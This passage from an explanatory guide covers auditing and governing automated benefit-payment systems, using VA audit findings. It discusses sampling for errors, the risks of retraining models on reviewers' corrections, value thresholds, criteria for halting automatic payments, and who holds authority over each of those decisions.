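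Some faults are also easy to find because the software repeats them. A careful reading of a single decision would have exposed the missing evidence. A rule that affects only one claim in 1,000 is harder to test, because a random sample of 300 claims would miss it about 74% of the time. The agency should also write test claims that send the software through every rule, and rerun them whenever a rule or the law changes.

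VA disputed parts of the audit, maintaining that its automated decisions complied with all legal requirements and that regulations set no minimum number of favourable findings. Its staff had earlier agreed that the letters did not give proper notice of those findings. VA also questioned why the auditors had treated claims involving hypertension as more prone to error. The auditors replied that they had made no such finding, and had sampled 80 of these claims and 80 others to test an early suspicion.

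The weights in the sample support their reply. Each hypertension claim represented about 12 decisions and each of the others about 90, because hypertension claims were much less common. The estimate of 418 wrong payments therefore appears to come from five errors among the hypertension claims and four among the rest, which is almost the same error rate in both groups.

VA dropped the requirement for long explanations in March 2025, the month auditors first presented their findings. That may be sensible for simple claims, but a new audit would find fewer procedural faults even if the software produced identical decisions. The auditors reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

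VA revised its checklist and consulted its lawyers about the plan it had sent to Congress. The VA Office of Inspector General closed both recommendations on 8 July 2026. The recommendation to make automated decisions and letters comply with the law was still open in August. VA had planned to move to a new platform in April and finish the repairs by the end of October.

### Retraining a model on reviewers' corrections

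If a predictive model selects the payments to hold, the agency may want to retrain it on what reviewers found. In the earlier example, 2,000 of 100,000 payments were wrong, and the risk score held 1,200 of them along with 9,800 correct ones. Reviewers caught 60% of the wrong payments. If they also wrongly stopped 5% of the correct ones, the agency's records would look like this:

| | Recorded as wrong | Recorded as right |
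|---|---|---|
| Payments that were wrong | 720 | 480 approved by reviewers and 800 never held |
| Payments that were right | 490 | 97,510 |

A model trained on these records would learn from 1,210 supposed errors, of which 490 were correct payments. It would also learn to treat 1,280 real errors as safe. If reviewers rarely notice wrong effective dates, the next version of the model will hold fewer payments that have them, and reviewers will have even fewer chances to notice them. If reviewers are quicker to believe warnings about claimants born abroad, those claimants' future scores would rise.

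*FAST$^2$* (2017), a paper on software that helps researchers select articles to read, also describes how one person's mistakes can mislead the model, and gives two remedies from earlier work. A majority vote corrects mistakes before the model learns from them, but needs at least three reviewers and at least doubles the work. Rechecking afterwards takes much less effort, but by then the model has learned from the mistakes.

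An agency shouldn't assume that an override is a correction. FedScoop reported that VA staff made nearly 10,000 unwarranted or poorly justified overrides of the agency's disability rating software between April and September 2024, and that they got no regular feedback on whether their overrides were right. *Human review*, a toolkit from the ICO, a UK regulator, recommends logging overrides with reasons and having a way to re-review an unreliable reviewer's work, so that these errors don't affect the system's later decisions.

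Random holds provide the missing examples. Each of the 890 payments held at random in the earlier example should count 100 times in training, because it represents 100 payments that the score passed. Only about eight of the 890 would be wrong, which is too few to teach a model much, but a year of random holds would give nearly 100 wrong payments. The agency should have two people review the held payments independently, since an ordinary reviewer would find only about five of the eight. It should also keep some of these cases out of training to test the new model.

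### Evidence for raising a threshold

Suppose an agency wants to raise its value threshold from 6,500 to 10,000. On the earlier assumptions, reviewing a payment of 10,000 is worthwhile only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 1.3%. The agency should therefore be confident that fewer than 1.3% of payments between 6,500 and 10,000 are wrong. This would take about 230 thorough checks if they found no errors, or about 360 if they found one.

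Caseworkers already review every payment in that range, so the agency doesn't need to hold additional ones. But it should check a random sample of the reviewed payments again, more thoroughly, because the number of corrections alone doesn't show the error rate.

Raising a threshold in line with inflation needs less evidence. If a staff shortage forces the increase, the agency should set a date for returning to the old threshold. After any increase, it should continue to hold randomly selected payments that fall between the old and new thresholds.

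### When to lower it or stop automatic payment

A bad month is harder to explain away if the agency has decided in advance how many errors will trigger action. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 1%, checks 300 straight-through payments a month, and acts when it finds seven or more errors. If the true rate is 1%, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rises to 3%, it has about an 80% chance of noticing in the first month. In its toolkit, the ICO also asks organisations to document the sample size and acceptable tolerance, and suggests manual reviews when performance falls below that tolerance.

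If the agency discovers a new fraud or changes the software that reads documents, it should hold every payment that depends on the suspect rule or document, whatever its size, without waiting for the monthly sample. Lowering the value threshold may be the wrong response. If the fault affects payments of 300, lowering the threshold from 6,500 to 3,000 would still miss them and would fill the queue with unrelated claims.

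Appeals can reveal problems earlier than a sample can, but less precisely. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that VA's count of errors in gathering evidence rose from over 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in 2026, as the department expanded a tool that collects and summarises records. VA denies that the tool causes errors. People decide these claims, and the count would also rise if veterans filed more of them. The figures therefore don't prove that the tool is at fault, but they are a good reason to compare similar claims with and without it.

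When the law changes, the affected automated payments should stop immediately. VA did not stop its automated burial payments on 5 January 2023, when more families became entitled to the cost of transporting a veteran's remains. The fixed-rules software could not check the itemised bills, so it should have passed these claims to staff, but VA had not given it a rule to do so. Congress had passed the law two years earlier, but the office in charge did not fully understand the change until March 2023, and VA did not add the rule until August.

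VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025) estimated that 83% of about 12,500 claims completed from January 2023 to March 2024 had an error. About 16% of the claims led to underpayments, worth $1.9 million in total, or roughly $950 each, which is below most value thresholds. The software had also denied about 4,000 transport claims too early, which VA later corrected and paid. The software handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly, so VA could have kept paying those automatically and held only the transport part from the day the law took effect.

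A complete stop is harder to justify because it takes so much caseworker time. In the earlier example, sending all 89,000 straight-through payments to caseworkers would take about 31,000 hours a month, or the work of 240 people. The agency should stop all automatic payments if one goes out without a required sign-off, if entries disappear from the approval log, or if it finds a serious fault and can't tell which payments are affected. Even then, it could continue regular payments that a person has already approved, provided the fault has not altered them. It should decide in advance who will handle urgent cases and which households will get interim payments.

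### Who decides

Stopping payments has to be quick, while raising a threshold can wait for evidence, so the two decisions need different people.

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Hold payments that depend on a suspect rule | The manager on duty, immediately |
| Stop all automatic payments | The manager on duty, with the director's confirmation the same day |
| Restart automatic payments | The director, after someone outside the software team has tested the repair |
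| Raise a threshold | The director, after internal audit has checked the sample |

The people who propose a higher threshold should not be the only ones who check the evidence, especially if their targets depend on fast payment. Philadelphia's managers defended an implausible pace while their office needed the output. The software that makes the payment decisions should not have permission to change a threshold or restart itself.

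Monitoring software can still alert staff to a problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has the monitor decide whether a case meets the rule for escalation and a named person decide what to do. That person needs options besides continuing or stopping, such as adding a fixed check or restricting the software to simpler claims. The agency should also say how long a stop can last before the director must decide again, because claimants whose payments are correct have to wait during the stop.
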